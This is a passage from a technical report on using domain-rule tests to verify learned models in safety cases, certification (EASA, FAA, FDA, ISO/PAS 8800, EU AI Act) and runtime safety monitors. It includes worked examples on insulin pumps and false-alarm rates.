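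The weather data has a similar problem. *WIND* (2026) notes that ERA5 does not strictly conserve mass and energy, because the process that fits it to observations adds and removes both. A learned model that copies these errors will look consistent in any test that uses ERA5 as its reference. Kasteleyn and colleagues repeated their tests with a second reference, ECMWF's own operational analysis. They reached the same conclusions about conservation, but one ranking reversed. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM had appeared to predict how temperature falls with height more realistically than the physics-based forecast when compared with ERA5, but the physics-based forecast did better when compared with the operational analysis.

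Both references come from ECMWF and rely partly on its physics-based model, so agreement between them can't rule out a shared error. For the pipe, an engineer can find such an error by measuring the water temperature at the outlet. If a surrogate models a system that nobody has built yet, the engineer can't measure it and has to look for measurements from a similar system.

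## Using rule tests in certification and in operation

Someone has to decide whether a system that contains a learned model is safe enough to use. Developers often support that decision with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument starts from what could harm people and works down to claims that tests, analyses or measurements can support. A rule test usually supports only one of these claims.

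### A short argument from hazard to result

In this invented example, an insulin pump chooses doses with the help of a learned glucose forecast.

| Step | Content | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The pump gives insulin when glucose is already low | An analysis of what else could cause this, such as a faulty sensor |
| Requirement | The forecast must not rise because the pump gives more insulin | Accuracy measurements, because a forecast can meet this requirement and still be far too high |
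| Rule | Adding up to 2 units of insulin to a record must not raise the forecast for an hour ahead by more than 1 mg/dL | A clinician's confirmation that the rule is true for these patients, and a reason for the tolerance |
| Result | No violations on 3,000 records, each from a different patient chosen at random | Evidence that these patients resemble the pump's users, and that the tested model is the one in the pump |

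By the calculation in the previous section, the result supports a violation rate below about 0.1 per cent. A pump that forecasts every five minutes makes about 1.05 million forecasts in ten years, so up to 1,050 of them could respond to insulin in the wrong direction. The developers would need more than three million independent records to show with random tests that the number is at most one.

Adding a dose limit that does not use the forecast is more practical. If every wrong response led to a dangerous dose and the limit missed 1 in 1,000 of these doses, about one would get through in ten years. This estimate is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. If both rely on the same glucose sensor, a single bad reading could make both fail, so the safety case also needs evidence about the sensor.

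The University of York's guidance for safety cases covers turning requirements into rules. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson call this step *requirement encoding* and note that it takes knowledge of the application, because part of a requirement's meaning is only implicit in its wording. They also want test cases to correspond to something meaningful in the system's use. For a self-driving car, coping with different weather is more meaningful than coping with a change in image contrast. When a model violates a requirement, the test results should contain enough detail for someone to fix the cause.

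Ashmore and colleagues write that formal verification provides "irrefutable evidence" that a model satisfies its specified properties. The safety case must still show that the formula the solver checked matches the program in service.

### Aviation

Standards for aircraft software assume that engineers specify the software's behaviour and can trace the code to requirements. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why this works badly for neural networks. Nobody can link a single weight to a requirement. The usual measure of test coverage is also useless, because a single input can exercise every unit in the network. Domain rules solve part of this problem because each rule is an explicit requirement, and testers can trace each test to the rule it checks.

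The most detailed European text is a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024. It is guidance and not law, though EASA may refer to it when it agrees requirements with an applicant. The paper lists numbered objectives, and domain rules could help to meet several of them:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | How domain rules could help |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | Record the safety, functional and operational requirements for the learned component | A rule can be one of these requirements |
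| DA-03, DA-07 | Define the operating conditions and have experts review their ranges and how they depend on each other | The review also helps to set each rule's valid domain |
| LM-13 | Test edge cases, inputs outside the operating conditions, and adversarial inputs | A guided search can find such inputs |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the final model | Running the same rules on both can expose a difference |
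| IMP-11 | Test the integrated model against all its requirements | The rules run again on the aircraft's hardware |
| SU-01 | Record the accuracy of the reference model behind a surrogate | The rules can also test the reference model |

None of these objectives mentions metamorphic relations, directional rules or conservation laws as a way to test a model, so an applicant who wants credit for such tests has to explain why they are suitable. The paper does describe formal methods as promising for LM-13, but limited to local evaluations in the research of the time. The proofs for braking distance and collision avoidance covered much larger regions, but only for small networks.

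EASA expects a surrogate's accuracy to match the credibility of the physics-based model, unless the applicant compensates for the difference. It describes a surrogate that replaces such a model as "another step away from reality".

The evidence a surrogate needs may depend on how engineers use it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Engineers could then use an unqualified wing-temperature surrogate to narrow down a hundred designs, provided they check the chosen design by other means. If they relied on the surrogate's predicted temperature in a safety-related decision, the surrogate would need qualification in proportion to the risk.

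EASA is still writing its rules for AI. In 2022 it issued a final special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, because the specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability and ethics. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that the proposal was still waiting for EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

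EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August.

The planned industry standard is also unfinished. SAE and EUROCAE are writing it together, as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft was open for comment in August 2025. That month's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027. A test report written in December 2026 therefore cannot claim compliance with a published ED-324.

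The United States has started from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Collins Aerospace agreed on the evidence for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is a surrogate for an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins described the network, its operating conditions and its training data, and supplied test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA and Collins chose this function because a mistake would have minor consequences and the pilot makes the decision. EASA is similarly cautious, and will initially exclude learned components from its two most critical assurance levels.

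### Road vehicles, medical devices and the EU AI Act

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification that supplements existing safety standards for road vehicles. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, verify and validate the component, and build an assurance argument from the evidence. In such an argument, the safe-distance rule could serve as a requirement, and the results of checking the component against it could be part of the evidence.

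US law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on plans for such changes to AI-enabled devices. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each change, its risks, and the method and acceptance criteria for testing it. Rule tests suit this arrangement because a manufacturer can specify the rules and tolerances in the plan and rerun the tests after every retraining. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what to submit for AI-enabled devices more broadly. That draft emphasizes measured performance in the intended patients, which rule tests cannot replace.

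The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer defines in advance. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. Neither article mentions rule-based tests or prescribes any other technique. Recording a tolerance before the run fits Article 9's requirement to define thresholds in advance.

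Whether these articles apply directly depends on the product. For aircraft, they take effect through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own specifications. A change to the Act in May 2026 also removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026) write in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the European Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into the separate machinery regulation.

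### Running the rules on live outputs

A *safety monitor* checks a system while it operates and triggers a corrective action when it detects a violation. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, emphasise that a monitor should be simple, so that it is more reliable than the system it checks. Many domain rules are simple enough to use in a monitor, since they take only a few lines of code.

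A monitor can check range, compound and most balance rules on each output as it arrives, though a missing flow meter can make a balance impossible to check. To check a temporal rule, the monitor has to store recent outputs, but it does not have to rerun the model.

Checking a directional or invariance rule usually requires a second run of the model on a changed input. A driving model that makes ten predictions a second has 100 milliseconds for each, which may not be enough for two runs. An insulin pump with five minutes between forecasts has plenty of time. If the pump compares several doses before choosing one, it already has a glucose forecast for each, so the monitor can check without extra runs that no larger dose leads to a higher forecast.

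Rules are harder to write for models that interpret camera images. Ferreira and colleagues start with a simple case, a robot that must not hit a person. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A car's emergency braking is harder to monitor, because the car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. The monitor cannot distinguish the two from a simple laser signal, and a car that stopped for every detected object would be of little use. The camera images contain the missing information, but extracting it requires the kind of model that the monitor is supposed to check.

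One solution is to check whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another. In 2020, Kang and colleagues introduced *model assertions*, short functions that inspect a model's inputs and outputs and flag likely errors. One assertion flags a vehicle that briefly disappears from a video. Another flags three heavily overlapping detections, since three vehicles can't occupy the same space. For heart recordings, an assertion flags a diagnosis that changes and changes back within 30 seconds.

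A monitor that checks rules during operation reduces the harm from a defect but does not remove the defect. Before release, testers can choose their inputs, repeat a suspicious run and ask an expert whether the rule applied. A monitor must decide immediately on whatever input occurs, so it has to determine from sensor readings whether the case is in the rule's valid domain. For the wing-temperature rules, it would need a signal showing whether the anti-icing system is on. However, it can catch violations in conditions that no tester thought of.

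### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has a better option than acting on the suspect output. A power-grid surrogate can pass the case to the conventional solver, if there is time to run it. An insulin pump can return to a preset background rate. A car has fewer good options, because braking hard on a motorway when nothing is wrong can cause a crash.

EASA suggests that a monitor could disable the AI-based system and hand over to a traditional backup. The safety assessment then also has to cover the monitor and backup, and may require them to be independent of the learned component. EASA does not accept such safeguards as a substitute for a safety assessment.

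The system should also record the inputs, the output, the rule that failed and the action taken. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled brake fails to recognise a person. The forklift keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. With a record, developers can investigate an alarm as they would a violation found in testing.

### False alarms

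A false-alarm rate that looks low in a test report can make a monitor unusable. A model that makes 10 predictions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If 1 per cent of them cause a false alarm, the monitor raises 360 an hour, or one every ten seconds. For the monitor to raise only one every ten hours, the rate would have to fall to 1 in 360,000 predictions.

Real errors can easily get lost among false alarms. Suppose the model is wrong once in 10,000 predictions, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these errors. In an average hour, it catches about three errors and raises about 360 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. A driver or operator would soon stop paying attention to them.

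Kang and colleagues reported much better figures for their assertions. In the samples of flagged cases they inspected, 88 to 100 per cent were real errors, including some where the model was highly confident. But this share depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on the assertion, so it would be lower for the same assertion on a model that rarely makes mistakes. The figures also don't measure how many errors the assertions missed.

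Another common kind of monitor raises an alarm when the input looks unlike the training data. In a driving simulator, one such monitor, SelfOracle, predicted 77 per cent of failures such as leaving the road, up to six seconds ahead. This detection rate is meaningful only together with the false-alarm rate at the same setting. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions, because a model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one.

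Engineers can reduce false alarms by loosening the tolerance. If a monitor checked the heat balance of the invented pipe ten times a second, with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 °C, a perfect model would trigger about 97 alarms an hour at a tolerance of 0.9 °C. A tolerance of 1.5 °C would cut the rate to about one every two days, if the errors follow a normal distribution that far from the mean. However, the monitor would then miss 95 per cent of individual predictions that are 1 °C too high.

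Averaging is better for a system that changes slowly. Averaging 100 independent readings over ten seconds reduces the random error from 0.3 °C to 0.03 °C, so the monitor can use a tight tolerance and still raise few false alarms. Averaging does not correct the error of a meter that always reads high.

A faster system can wait for several alarms in a row. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 28 hours if false alarms were independent. But consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If each one has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, runs of three or more would occur about 45 times an hour. Engineers therefore need to measure false alarms on continuous recordings, not on separate images. Waiting for the third alarm also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels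 6 metres.

### A checklist for reviewing a rule-test report

For early talks with applicants, EASA suggests that authorities ask what a system should not be used for and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions. A reviewer of a rule-test report needs to ask more specific questions:

| Subject | Question | Reason to send the report back |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Which hazard does each rule help to control? | The safety case cites a pass but no requirement depends on it |
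| Rules | Where does each rule come from, and who confirmed it? | A language model proposed the rule and no expert reviewed it |
| Training | Which rules did the developers use to train or select the model? | The report presents these rules as independent evidence |
| Valid domain | When does each rule apply, and why? | The testers excluded conditions only because the model failed there |
| Tolerance | What is the tolerance, in physical units, and what justifies it? | The testers changed it after seeing the results |
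| Sampling | How did the testers choose the inputs, and how many are independent? | The report treats the number of violations found by a search as a failure rate |
| If-then rules | How often was the condition true? | The rule passed because its condition never occurred |
| Failed cases | How large was the worst violation, where did it occur, and what caused it? | The report gives only a total |
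| Skipped cases | How many cases had no verdict, and why? | The pass rate counts them as passes |
| Sensitivity | Which seeded faults did the rules catch and miss? | Nobody checked whether the rules can detect a faulty model |
| Model version | Do the tested weights, preprocessing code and numerical software match those in service? | Developers retrained or converted the model after the tests and did not repeat them |
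| Live checks | How many false alarms occur per hour, and what does the system do after an alarm? | The report gives only a percentage per prediction |
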